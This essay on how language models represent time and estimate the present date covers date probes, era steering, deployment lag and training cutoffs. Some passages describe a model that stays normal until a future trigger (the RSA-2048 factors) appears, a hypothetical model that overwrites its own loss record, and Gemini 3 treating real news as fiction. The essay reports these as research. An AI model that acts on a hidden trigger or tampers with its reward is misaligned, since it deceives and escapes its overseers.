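Release dates are also subject dates, though less obviously. Stephen King published *It* in 1986, which is close to the novel's writing date. But the model received only the words "Stephen King's It", which a reviewer could have written in any year since.

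Only the headlines have labels that record when the text was published, but they usually appear within a day or so of the events they describe, which makes the two dates hard to separate. Gurnee and Tegmark favored such headlines by choosing news desks and pages likely to describe events with a definite place in time. One headline reads "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj". A model could arrive at 2020 from what it learned about when pilgrims had to keep their distance, without estimating when a journalist wrote the headline.

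More headlines of this kind would not help. Suppose the activations contain one direction that follows the subject date s and another that follows the writing date w. A probe can combine them as

estimate = αs + (1 − α)w

If s and w are equal for every training item, every value of α fits equally well. The value of α matters only when the dates differ. For the Moon-landing article, a probe with α = 1 would give 1969 and one with α = 0 would give 2009. If the two directions were equally strong, ridge regression would give α = 0.5, because weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than weights of 1 and 0. The probe would then date the article to 1989, which is neither the year of the landing nor the year of writing. All three probes would have equally good headline scores.

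Feuerstein and colleagues ran into the same limitation with a different method. They used *embeddings*, single lists of numbers that a model outputs for a whole text. They subtracted the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a time axis, then ranked other texts along it. On State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the better of two models reached a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect order and 0 is no relation. The method also worked on daily averages of newspaper articles from May 2020 to October 2025. However, an axis built from one period did not reliably order dates outside it. Feuerstein and colleagues acknowledge that writing date and subject date coincide in their data, and they leave texts where the two differ to future work. In preliminary tests, the ordering survived when they masked years, events and people's names. This suggests that the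 wording contains clues to the date, but the masked texts still had their topics, which change with the news.

To separate the date a text was written from the date of its subject, researchers would need texts in which the two differ. They could collect accounts of the Moon landing written in 1969, 1989, 2009 and 2019, remove the explicit dates, and test whether a probe can recover the year of writing. A second collection, written in a single year about events from many years, would show whether the date of the events shifts the probe's estimate. No published study appears to have probed a language model for writing date while holding the subject date fixed. The DeBERTa date predictor behind Chronologic has the closest labels, the dates when prose passages were written. But Underwood and colleagues trained the whole network to predict dates, so its success doesn't show what next-token training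 produces by itself.

Other probes have used different labels. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models explicit dates from 1990 to 2024 in several formats and fitted probes to the year printed in the input. In languages with plenty of training data, a higher R² correlated with better performance on tasks such as date arithmetic. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after a model had been through six successive stages of extra training, probes could distinguish things it had learned in the first stage from things it had learned in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy. These probes detect training order, which in shuffled training is unrelated to when people wrote the texts.

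None of these labels is the present date, and an ordinary probing dataset could hardly include it. Gurnee and Tegmark collected their activations during one project, so the present date was practically the same for every headline. If all the labels are equal, the denominator of R² is zero and the score is undefined. Repeating the experiment later would not help, because the weights are frozen. The same headline produces the same activations in 2023 and in 2026, apart from small numerical differences, so no probe could distinguish the two runs.

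### A timeline from word counts

If nothing in the model measures time, why do years line up at all? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the pattern to how often words occur near each other. They counted pairs of words within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. For words i and j, they compared the frequency of the pair, P_ij, with the frequency expected if the words were unrelated, P_i·P_j. Their measure is close to

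M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j))

When word vectors are learned from these counts, multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding the results gives approximately their entry in the table M.

For calendar years, each entry in the co-occurrence table depends mainly on the gap between the two years. "1850" and "1855" occur together more often than chance, by about as much as "1950" and "1955" do, and this excess shrinks as the gap grows. Karkada and colleagues model this as M_ij = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|/σ), where x is a year's position on the timeline and σ sets how quickly the association fades. They prove that the main patterns in such a table are sine and cosine waves along the timeline. A wave with frequency k has amplitude √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so slower waves are stronger.

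The slowest wave rises over most of the timeline, so it alone puts most years in order. The next slowest peaks in the middle. Plotting each year by its values on these two waves gives a smooth open curve, a little like a horseshoe, and the faster waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can recover the year by adding the waves with suitable weights, as a Fourier series builds a straight line out of sines. The squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves used.

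The real counts fit the model well but not perfectly. The curve from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years. Karkada and colleagues found a similar curve in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, when they gave it the words "In the year" followed by years from 1700 to 2020. Their proofs cover only word vectors, so the evidence for language models is the resemblance between the curves.

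The pattern can persist without information from sentences that mention two dates together. Karkada and colleagues tested this with months, which form a circle because December leads back to January. They replaced the count of how often each pair of months appears together with the value expected by chance, which removed direct information about which months are close. The word vectors still placed the months in a circle in the right order.

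The information survived in the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year, which raises or lowers the frequency of each seasonal word:

P(i | t) = P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

Here tᵢ is the season in which word i is most common, and g is a function that peaks at zero and falls on both sides. Averaging over the year makes the association between any two seasonal words depend only on the gap between their seasons. The resulting wave spans all the seasonal words and gets stronger as their number grows. Deleting the month pairs changes 144 entries in a table of 625 million, which is far too few to disturb the wave. In a smaller test, the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while number words such as "one" and "seventeen"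 did not restore it.

They did not repeat the deletion with years. The same argument should apply to years, since words such as "telegraph", "jazz" and "smartphone" are more common in some decades than others, but this is an inference from the results for months.

These results show that an orderly representation of time can arise from text statistics alone. They also suggest why that representation doesn't supply the present date. If associations depend only on the intervals between years, nothing distinguishes the present year from any other. The years of the world wars do stand out, but only because people have written so much about them.

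### Steering a model between eras

A stronger test of such a direction is *steering*, which means pushing the activations along it and checking whether the output changes as expected. An, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for whole historical eras in *Time Travel Engine*. They divided English into Old (450 to 1150), Middle (1150 to 1500), Early Modern (1500 to 1700) and Modern, and divided Chinese similarly.

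To find a direction for an era, the researchers told a model to answer as someone living then, on tasks such as describing a spring morning or explaining how to treat a fever. They averaged the activations over these answers and subtracted the average for the same tasks answered as a modern person. In some versions, they also mixed in average activations from real historical texts and fitted a smooth curve through the eras to estimate directions for the periods in between. While the model wrote, they added the direction to its activations, scaled to between 5 and 15 per cent of the activations' size.

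When asked how to live a good life, a base version of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights normally replied in modern English, but with the Early Modern vector it began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". It also generally predicted real historical texts best when the steering vector matched their era. The mixture equation describes this behaviour, since changing the date d changes the probabilities for the next word.

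An and colleagues tried to find out how much of this is only style. They collected sentences with the same meaning in the language of each era, used them to find the main directions of style, and removed those directions from the era vectors. Then they steered the models towards a past era while asking about modern scientific or technological concepts. They measured what share of the things named in the answers came from after the target era, with a lower share being better.

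| Model | Anachronisms with the full vector | After removing style |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.193 | 0.169 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, assistant | 0.384 | 0.345 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0.193 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B, assistant | 0.276 | 0.359 |

Two models improved slightly and two got worse. The standard deviations are around 0.2, so most of these changes mean little. If the vectors worked only through the styles that An and colleagues removed, anachronisms should have risen sharply everywhere, and they didn't. But the method removes only the strongest linear traces of style, so much of a period's style may remain. In the Old era, removing style did increase anachronisms, and An and colleagues concede that "when" is tied to "how" in current models.

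An and colleagues' experiments across languages suggest that their vectors encode a good deal of style and language. When they added the Old English vector to a Chinese request for a poem about a snowstorm, the model answered in Old English. A vector that represented only the date should have produced ancient Chinese. They interpret the result as a sign of a robust representation that unites time and language, but it is equally good evidence that the vector encodes much more than a date.

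Even a vector free of style would not separate the writing date from the subject date. A person from 1600 who describes daily life writes in the English of 1600 about the tools and illnesses of that time, so the instructions behind the vectors change both dates together. They also change the imagined writer's present, but not the date on which the model runs.

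## Why does shuffled training give no reward for knowing the present date?

Next-token training rewards a model for working out when a text was written, but not for knowing the present date. There are three separate reasons for this: the model does not receive a clock as input, a clock would not improve its predictions during shuffled training, and no training text comes from the period when people use the finished model.

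### The clock is not an input

A frozen model's probabilities depend only on its weights θ and the context:

p_θ(next | context)

The calendar date does not appear in this expression. The computer that runs the model has a clock, but the model receives the date only if software writes it into the context. If a developer sends the undated Moon-landing article and nothing else, the model returns the same probabilities in December 2027 as in December 2026, apart from tiny rounding differences.

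Its answers can still vary, because chat software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. But the chance of each answer stays the same. Suppose a user asks a model for the current year, and in that context it answers "2026" with probability 0.8. It is then right 80 per cent of the time in 2026. In 2027 it can be right at most 20 per cent of the time, because all the other answers have to share the remaining probability. If q(y) is the probability of answering with year y, the general limit is

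Σ_y q(y) ≤ 1

A frozen model can concentrate its probability on one year or spread it over several, but it can't track the present date unless its context changes as time passes.

### Shuffling makes the clock useless for prediction

A record of the time would not lower the loss, although the weights change during training and could in principle come to hold one.

Let c be the clock time of a training step, and suppose a training run lasts from March to June 2026. The Moon-landing article might come up on 4 March or on 20 May. On either day, the word after "This week the three astronauts met President" is "Obama", because the author wrote the article in 2009. Shuffling makes c independent of the text, so

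p(next | context, c) = p(next | context)

and the mutual information between the clock and the next token is zero:

I(next; c | context) = H(next | context) − H(next | context, c) = 0

When training data is shuffled, knowing the time of the training step would not reduce the loss at all, whereas knowing the writing date reduced it by 0.193 nats in the earlier example with two possible years and two possible words.

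Predictions that varied with the clock would even increase the loss. Suppose that, given the context, each of two words has a probability of 0.5. A model that gave one of them 0.6 in March and 0.4 in May would have an average loss of 0.714 nats in both months, compared with 0.693 for a model that always gave each word 0.5. In general, a model that ignored the clock and always gave the average of the two months' predictions would do at least as well.

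Giving the model the current time during shuffled training would not help either. Dhingra and colleagues lowered the loss a little by labeling news articles by year, but the time of a training step is unrelated to the article used in that step, so the model could do no better than ignore it.

The independence is only approximate, because developers change the mixture of texts between stages of training. If the last stage contains more mathematics, a late training step makes mathematics slightly more likely, so the clock gives a little information about the opening words of a text. This information soon becomes redundant, since a few lines usually show that a text is mathematical. It also reflects the developers' schedule rather than the calendar date. Training on texts in chronological order would break the independence much more.

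### No training text comes from after the cutoff

Every training text has a writing date no later than the training cutoff, while the public uses the model after the cutoff. A novel in the training data may be set in 2040, but that is its subject date, and the novelist still wrote it before the cutoff.

Pretraining therefore never tests a model on text from the period in which people will use it, and even penalises the model for assigning probability to that period. Suppose a model has to predict the year printed at the foot of a recent web page, and it assigns 20 per cent of its probability to years after the cutoff in case the page is newer than it looks. The years that can be correct then get a fifth less probability, so the loss at that position rises by −log 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. Allowing for later years never reduces the loss during training and becomes useful only after release,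 when a user pastes in a page from last week.

Developers usually check a model on texts held back from training. If they choose those texts at random from the same collection, the check can't reveal this problem, because the held-back texts also predate the cutoff. *Distributional Shifts*, a short introduction on the forum LessWrong, explains that the i.i.d. assumption sometimes lets researchers prove that a method will generalise well, but in practice people want a model that works on new data with a somewhat different distribution.

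The lack of later examples also leaves open what a model will do when its context mentions later events. AI safety researchers have illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A model could behave normally unless its context contains the factors of this number. If no training text contains the factors, this model would have the same training loss as one that always behaves normally. It would not need to be told the date, because the factors are evidence that time has passed.

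### Could a model learn the date anyway?

A model can represent things that its training does not reward. *Fresh in memory*, described earlier, provides the clearest evidence. A small model learned about famous people under made-up names in six successive stages. The researchers then trained it for another 30 passes on all the data mixed together, which gave no reward for remembering which stage a name came from. Their probes, which had been over 90 per cent accurate, were still about 63 per cent accurate afterwards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers suggest that gradient descent puts no pressure on a model to erase distinctions that don't interfere with its task.

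The model could also use this information. After some extra training to name the stage in which each name was taught, it was correct for about 80 per cent of the names left out of that extra training. So a model can represent information even when training gives no reward for it. But this information came from teaching the groups one after another. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, the probes did no better than chance.

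A model's weights might also show how far its training has gone. They change at every step, and a researcher with saved copies can usually tell an early one from a late one by how well it predicts. The model's activations could plausibly carry a rough signal of the amount of training too. In *Fresh in memory*, training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved that group's average activations further towards the "recent" end of the scale.

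A signal that tracked progress through training would not reliably measure elapsed days, because developers pause and restart runs, and the same number of steps can take weeks on one cluster and months on another. The signal would also stop changing when training ended, so a model that could read it perfectly in December 2027 would learn only that its training was complete.

Texts about AI offer a more promising way to estimate the present date. Many give the training cutoffs, release dates and retirement dates of particular models. To predict these texts well, a model has to learn that developers release models some months after the cutoff and that people go on using them for a year or more. Training rewards this knowledge just as it rewards knowledge of the Moon landing. A capable model that recognises it is a language model in use could then use these facts to estimate the date. If its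 knowledge seems to end in mid-2026, the present date is probably late 2026 or later, and 2027 is quite likely.

Shuffled training neither supplies the present date nor rewards tracking it, but a model may still be able to estimate the date from things it learned for other reasons. That estimate depends only on the weights and the context, so it doesn't advance as the months pass. Next-token training doesn't test the estimate either. If a base model is continuing a July 2009 article about the Moon landing and reaches the words "today is", the right continuation is a day in July 2009, however well the model could reason about its own deployment.

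### Does i.i.d. training make a model indifferent to when it runs?

The argument about the present date is part of a wider debate in AI safety research. Researchers disagree about whether the behaviour of a model trained on independent examples will depend only on the example it is given, or might also depend on when and where the model is running and what its outputs will cause.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs whose predictions change the data they will see later. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. Such an incentive is *hidden* if the program would not learn the behaviour more often than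 chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. When the data really is i.i.d., predictions can't affect later examples, so the incentive to influence them is absent. The incentive to track the present date in shuffled training is also absent, because tracking it would not improve performance.

One experiment gave a program an incentive to accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later. The program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict. The high guess immediately added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to make it.

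The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large populations, the programs often made the high guess, even though the loss function was the same. Programs that had made their later tasks easier scored better in the comparisons that determined which ones were replaced.

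Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019), an essay he describes as very rough intuitions, explains why gradient descent alone tends not to find such tricks. Suppose a network could make a later example easier by giving a slightly worse answer on an earlier one. The gradient from the earlier example penalises the parts of the network responsible. The gradient from the later example reinforces whatever parts take advantage of the easier question, whether or not they helped to make it easy. Training therefore penalises the trick without specifically rewarding its benefit, and so tends to remove it. Likewise, even if a record of the time became useful at a later step, the gradient at the earlier step would not reward the network for preparing it.

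Selecting between whole models can still reward things that gradients don't. If a company repeatedly released whichever version gave the best answers about current dates in real use, it would favour models with good estimates of the present. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two Concepts of an "Episode"*, considers this kind of selection, including researchers who try many learning algorithms and keep the ones that work. He expects it to be weak compared with gradient descent. That seems reasonable for pretraining, though it depends on what developers measure when they choose between models.

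A model trained on independent examples can still learn to anticipate what comes later within each example. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that next-token training rewards thinking ahead when this helps with the immediate prediction, as in predicting the next move in a chess game. Gradients also flow back from later tokens to the computations on earlier ones, so training shapes those computations partly for their usefulness later in the text. Training therefore encourages a model to anticipate where the Moon-landing article is going, but gives it no comparable incentive to anticipate what will happen in the world after it produces its output.

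The i.i.d. assumption is also less accurate across generations of models than within a single run. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on predictions that influence what they predict, and notes that in machine learning this influence often appears as a change in the data distribution. If people publish text that a model wrote, or change their behaviour because of its answers, the next model's training data will be different, but the data a developer has already collected and shuffled will not change.

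The main disagreement is about what follows from the lack of a reward. Carlsmith defines an "incentivized episode" as the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about consequences. If a run lasts from 1 January to 1 July 2023, nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the gradients, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. But a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many as possible over all time, because both goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected for caring about consequences a trillion years away, although some people now care about them.

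A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the concept is confused and that it rules out by definition some things that may only be rare. Similarly, the clock has zero information value by construction if shuffling is perfect, but we would have to examine a particular developer's procedure to know whether it comes close to that.

Demski also notes that an indifferent training process may not produce an indifferent model. In the comments on his essay, Wei Dai gives an extreme case in which training might produce a model whose goal is a low number in the computer memory that stores its loss. The model would give good answers as long as that kept the number low, but might eventually overwrite the number instead. Another commenter would be very surprised by this, because such a goal requires a complicated representation of the computer, and simpler goals are more likely to emerge.

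If a model had a goal that extended beyond the current text, the date could be useful to it, and it might try to infer the date from context even if training never rewarded this. So i.i.d. training removes one pressure to track the present date, but it does not guarantee that a model will treat the date as irrelevant.

### Knowing every dated fact without knowing which date is now

Philosophers studied a similar gap long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) distinguishes beliefs about one's own position in the world from beliefs about what the world is like. "The meeting starts at noon" only describes the world, while "the meeting starts now" also locates the speaker in time.

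*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) describes a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he sits motionless in his office, then gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. He had believed all along that it started at noon, so that belief can't explain why he moved. Perry argues that replacing "now" with a description of the time doesn't help, since the professor would also have to believe that the description fits the present moment.

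Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes an insomniac who wonders what time it is. He knows what sort of world he lives in, and that he is awake for the whole night of 13–14 February 1978, but at 3:49 a.m. he still doesn't know that it is 3:49. Lewis argues that the insomniac lacks knowledge of his own place in the world, not another fact about it, and that an encyclopedia is no worse for being "neither signpost nor clock".

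The analogy holds well for dated facts. A frozen model could have learned the correct date of every event up to its cutoff and still have nothing that marks one date as the present. Perry's example of Heimson, which Lewis also discusses, applies to two runs of the same model. Heimson is a madman who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. His head might match Hume's in every way relevant to this belief, yet only Hume is right. Similarly, two runs with the same context can perform the same computation and both answer "2026", but only the one that takes place in 2026 is right.

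Perry's Rip Van Winkle resembles a frozen model too. He wakes after twenty years with the same beliefs he had when he fell asleep, and many of them, such as that he is a young man, have become false. But Rip's beliefs about the present were correct when he fell asleep. A base model has no single past moment when its beliefs about the present were correct, because each training text has its own "now" and shuffling presents the texts in no particular order.

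The insomniac knows all the relevant facts about the night except what time it is now. A model also lacks ordinary facts about everything after its cutoff, often including its own release date. Learning those facts would remove some of its uncertainty about the present date. For example, if its context contained a report of an election in November 2027, it could rule out every earlier date.

People also have senses that keep supplying evidence about where and when they are. Lewis discusses Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. However many books Lingens reads, he can't work out where he is or find his way out without also using what he sees around him. A model's context can provide similar evidence, but it may contain nothing about the present, as when a developer sends only an article from 2009.

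Philosophers still disagree about whether beliefs of this kind challenge standard theories of belief. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan describes the view that they do as the received view and contrasts it with a sceptical position. The argument about language models does not depend on which view is right, or on whether a model has beliefs. It requires only that the model's output is a function of its weights and context, and that neither changes merely because time has passed.

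## What must be added to document dating to estimate the present?

When a user types a message to a chatbot, the message is written on the present date. A model that could perfectly date the newest message in a live conversation could therefore identify the present date. This seems to require only the skill of dating text, which training already rewards.

However, a model that applies this skill without adjustment will tend to give a date that is too early. One reason is that many requests are short and contain few clues. GPT-4o dated passages of a hundred tokens much better than passages of ten. "Can you check my grammar?" could come from any year in which people have used chatbots. When the clues are weak, the estimate depends mostly on the model's prior expectations about the year, which it learned from texts written before its cutoff.

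The newest message a model receives may itself be old. Researchers still run test questions from 2024 on models from 2026, and a company may send a model the same instructions for years. In these cases, even perfect document dating would give the date the text was written rather than the present date.

### The same clue with two priors

Bayes' rule shows how expectations and clues combine:

p(d | context) = p(context | d) · p(d) / Σ_y p(context | y) · p(y)

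Here p(d) is the *prior*, the probability of year d before looking at the context. The *likelihood*, p(context | d), is the probability that a text from that year would contain these clues. The result is the *posterior*, the probability of year d given these clues. The sum runs over all possible years y and makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose a model's training data runs to the end of 2025, and a prompt mentions a product that went on sale late that year. The numbers in this example are invented.

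| Year | Likelihood of the mention | Prior from training data | Posterior | Prior for a model in use | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 14% | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 84% | 0 | 0% |
| 2026 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 60% |
| 2027 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% | 0.4 | 40% |

The small likelihoods for 2023 and 2024 allow for early rumours about the product. The likelihood for 2025 is half that of the later years because the product was not on sale for most of 2025. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so dividing them all by a thousand would not change the estimate.

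With the training prior, the model gives 2025 a probability of 84 per cent, which is sensible for a page from its training data. With the prior for a model in use, the same clue leaves the probabilities unchanged at 60 per cent for 2026 and 40 per cent for 2027, because the mention is equally likely in both years. Both calculations use the same clue and likelihoods, so the second gives a later date only because its prior accounts for people using the model after its training data ends.

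Statisticians call this kind of change *prior shift*, and it often has a simple correction. You multiply each year's posterior by the ratio of the new prior to the old one, then rescale the results so they sum to one. The correction fails here. The ratio for 2025 is 0/0.3, which eliminates the year that was most probable. The ratio for 2026 is 0.6/0, which is undefined, and the training posterior for 2026 is zero anyway.

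The model therefore also needs likelihoods for years not covered by its training data. It can extrapolate these from past patterns, such as how often people mentioned earlier products one or two years after launch. If it predicts that mentions of this product will halve by 2027, the likelihood for that year falls to 0.4 and the posterior becomes 75 per cent for 2026 and 25 per cent for 2027.

A real model never gives a year a probability of exactly zero, but a very small prior has nearly the same effect. If the training prior in the table put 1 per cent on 2026 and shrank the others accordingly, the posterior for 2026 would be only about 5 per cent. Stronger clues could overcome that, unless the model has another way to explain them. Suppose a prompt contains news reports dated 2026. Either the present year is 2026, or it is 2024 and the reports are fiction. If the model gives the first explanation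 a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the second a prior of 1 in 100, and both explain the reports equally well, it will favour fiction by 100 to 1.

The post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Pro that fits this pattern. In February 2026, the model mistook search results about current events for satire or a simulation, though it nearly always reached a reasonable answer eventually. A commenter on the post suggested telling models, in a document about what it is like to be an AI, that their knowledge will at some point be months out of date. This would lead models to give more weight to the years after their cutoff, without the document naming any of them.

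### How long after the cutoff?

A prior for a model in use combines an estimate of the training cutoff with an estimate of the deployment lag:

p(present = t) = Σ_c p(cutoff = c) · p(lag = t − c)

where c runs over the possible cutoffs. The formula assumes that the lag does not depend on the cutoff, which is only roughly true, since developers have changed how quickly they release and replace models.

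The lag has two parts, the delay between a model's cutoff and its release, and the time since release. Public records give a good idea of both. The table covers four Claude models. Its release and retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, its page on Fable 5.1 and its *Model deprecations* page. The cutoff for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and the cutoff for Haiku 3 from *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), a test of how recent a model's knowledge is.

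| Model | Training data ends | Release | Retirement | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 7 to 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2 to 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | June 2027 at the earliest | 5 to at least 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | September 2027 at the earliest | 3 to at least 15 |

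Other developers' delays vary too. According to dates Pęzik and colleagues collected, xAI released Grok 3 about three months after its stated cutoff, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b about thirteen months after its own.

The lag is therefore a range. If people used Fable 5 evenly over its first year, about 56 per cent of conversations would take place in 2026 and 44 per cent in 2027, close to the invented 60/40 prior above. The actual share for 2026 is probably higher, because Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 as the newest Fable model after twelve weeks.

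A model that estimates its own lag from texts about older models will overestimate it if developers have since shortened the delay. Even a well-calibrated estimate can often be wrong. A model with the 60/40 prior should answer "2026" if it has to name a single year, but that answer would be wrong in two conversations out of five.

### Why the last months before the cutoff are thin

The formula also requires an estimate of the model's own cutoff. A model's knowledge of events usually becomes patchy well before its last training text, because people keep writing about a period for years afterwards. A model that places its cutoff where its knowledge seems to run out is therefore likely to place it too early.

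Suppose people write 40 texts about an event in the month it happens and two a month for the next five years, for a total of 160. If the training data ends just after the first month, it contains only 40 of them. The event then has a quarter of the coverage of an equally important event from five years earlier, even if the developer collected every text available.

The way developers collect web pages makes the imbalance larger. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on every version and called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's *effective cutoff*. The RedPajama models had trained on a copy of Wikipedia from 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019.

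Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data to find out why. Over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia texts in it were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many older versions of articles, some from as far back as 2016. Software for removing duplicates often misses these copies because they differ slightly. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (Ai2, 2025) notes that researchers could trace such causes in Ai2's OLMo models because the models' training data is public.

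The mismatch is avoidable. Pythia and two other families of models were trained on a collection that deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and their perplexity was lowest on article versions from about that date. A version of Pythia trained on the same collection without duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff. These results come from testing models from 2023 or earlier on versions of Wikipedia articles, so they don't show how large the mismatch is in current models.

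Anthropic's figures suggest that some later models also have less knowledge of the final months covered by their training data. The company trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on data up to July 2025, five months past the model's reliable cutoff. For Fable 5, the training data and the reliable cutoff end in the same month.

Pęzik and colleagues looked for thinning in models' knowledge by asking 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They used another language model to score each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method to find the dates when the average score changed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a stated cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Grok 4 averaged about 1.7 until close to its stated cutoff of November 2024. A model that declines to answer scores badly even if it knows the answer,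 so the scores reflect caution as well as knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29 per cent of the questions in the first period and 47 per cent in the second.

A model will estimate its cutoff too early if it places it where its knowledge becomes patchy. Pęzik and colleagues also list the cutoffs that models gave when asked. For the 23 models whose developers had published a cutoff, the model's answer was earlier than the published date in 17 cases, the same in six, and later in none.

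Thin data is probably only part of the explanation. OpenAI published a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years earlier. September 2021 is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The newer model may be repeating ChatGPT's old answer, which was widespread on the web by then. Verb tenses give a much closer estimate. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, across 13 base models, the current year implied by verb tenses is on average only 0.85 years from the training cutoff. A model's stated cutoff can therefore be much less accurate than the information in its weights.

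If a model dates its cutoff too early and also underestimates the lag, the two errors add together. Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 runs in December 2026. If it estimates its cutoff as mid-2025 and adds no lag, its estimate of the present will be about eighteen months too early, with six months from the cutoff error and twelve from the omitted lag.

A model could correct for thin data the same way as for the lag. Its training data includes accounts of many earlier models that underestimated their cutoffs, so it could shift its own estimate later by a few months. Developers can also avoid the problem by supplying the cutoff and the current date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a slot for the current date and time.

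### Texts within texts

A context often contains texts written at different times. For example, a user in December 2026 might paste an August 1995 magazine review of Windows 95 and add a short question.

The model must work out which of these dates the answer depends on. If the user asks what the reviewer meant by "last week", the answer depends on the 1995 date. Answering "How old is this review?" requires both dates. "Should I upgrade?" is almost certainly about the user's computer in 2026, though a history student might want to know what a reader in 1995 should have done. If the user asks the model to continue the review, it should write as if it were 1995.

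If the model treats the whole context as one document, an 800-word review will outweigh an eight-word question. A method that adds up evidence word by word would then confidently conclude that the year is 1995, which is when the review was written but 31 years before the present.

To estimate the present date t, the model should separate the two texts:

p(review, question | t) = p(review | t) · p(question | review, t)

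Here p(review | t) is the probability that someone at date t would paste this review. It is zero before August 1995, because the review did not yet exist. After that, it depends on how many people at each date still want to discuss Windows 95. The reviewer's vocabulary shows that the review is old, but the words are the same whether a user pastes them in 2006 or 2026.

An old document sets an earliest possible date for the present but otherwise provides little evidence of it. With several genuine documents, the newest sets the limit. If a search returns articles from 1995, 2019 and November 2026, the present can't be earlier than November 2026, however many older articles the search also returns.

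Next-token training gives models many examples of such layers. Historians quote old letters, newspapers reprint their own archives, and people on forums reply to posts from years before. Predicting the text after a quotation requires switching from the date of the quoted words back to the date of the person quoting them. A conversation after release poses the same kind of problem, except that its outermost layer dates from after the training data ends.

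*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, describes how Gemini 3 Pro treated a nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI as fiction set in 2025, according to a summary of the model's reasoning. The post's author writes the newsletter and had asked the model to help edit it. If the newsletter was genuine, the present could not be earlier than 2025. The model appears to have kept its estimate of an earlier present and decided that the newsletter was fiction. This mistake might not affect corrections to punctuation, but it could easily affect fact-checking.

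### Can models reason about the date when asked?

The prior for a model in use applies only if the model recognises that it is in use. Laine, Chughtai and colleagues tested related abilities in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains more than 13,000 questions about a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. In some, the model must tell whether a prompt comes from an internal test or real use. All 16 models tested did better than chance on the dataset, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human level on some tasks.

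More recent models can reason about their position in time at some length. On 9 May 2026 the blogger sphelps, in *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, gave the same prompt to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Claude answered twice, once in its chat app and once in Claude Code, a tool for programmers. In the prompt, sphelps told the models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after their training cutoff, and to list what they could infer from it, with evidence and a confidence level for each claim.

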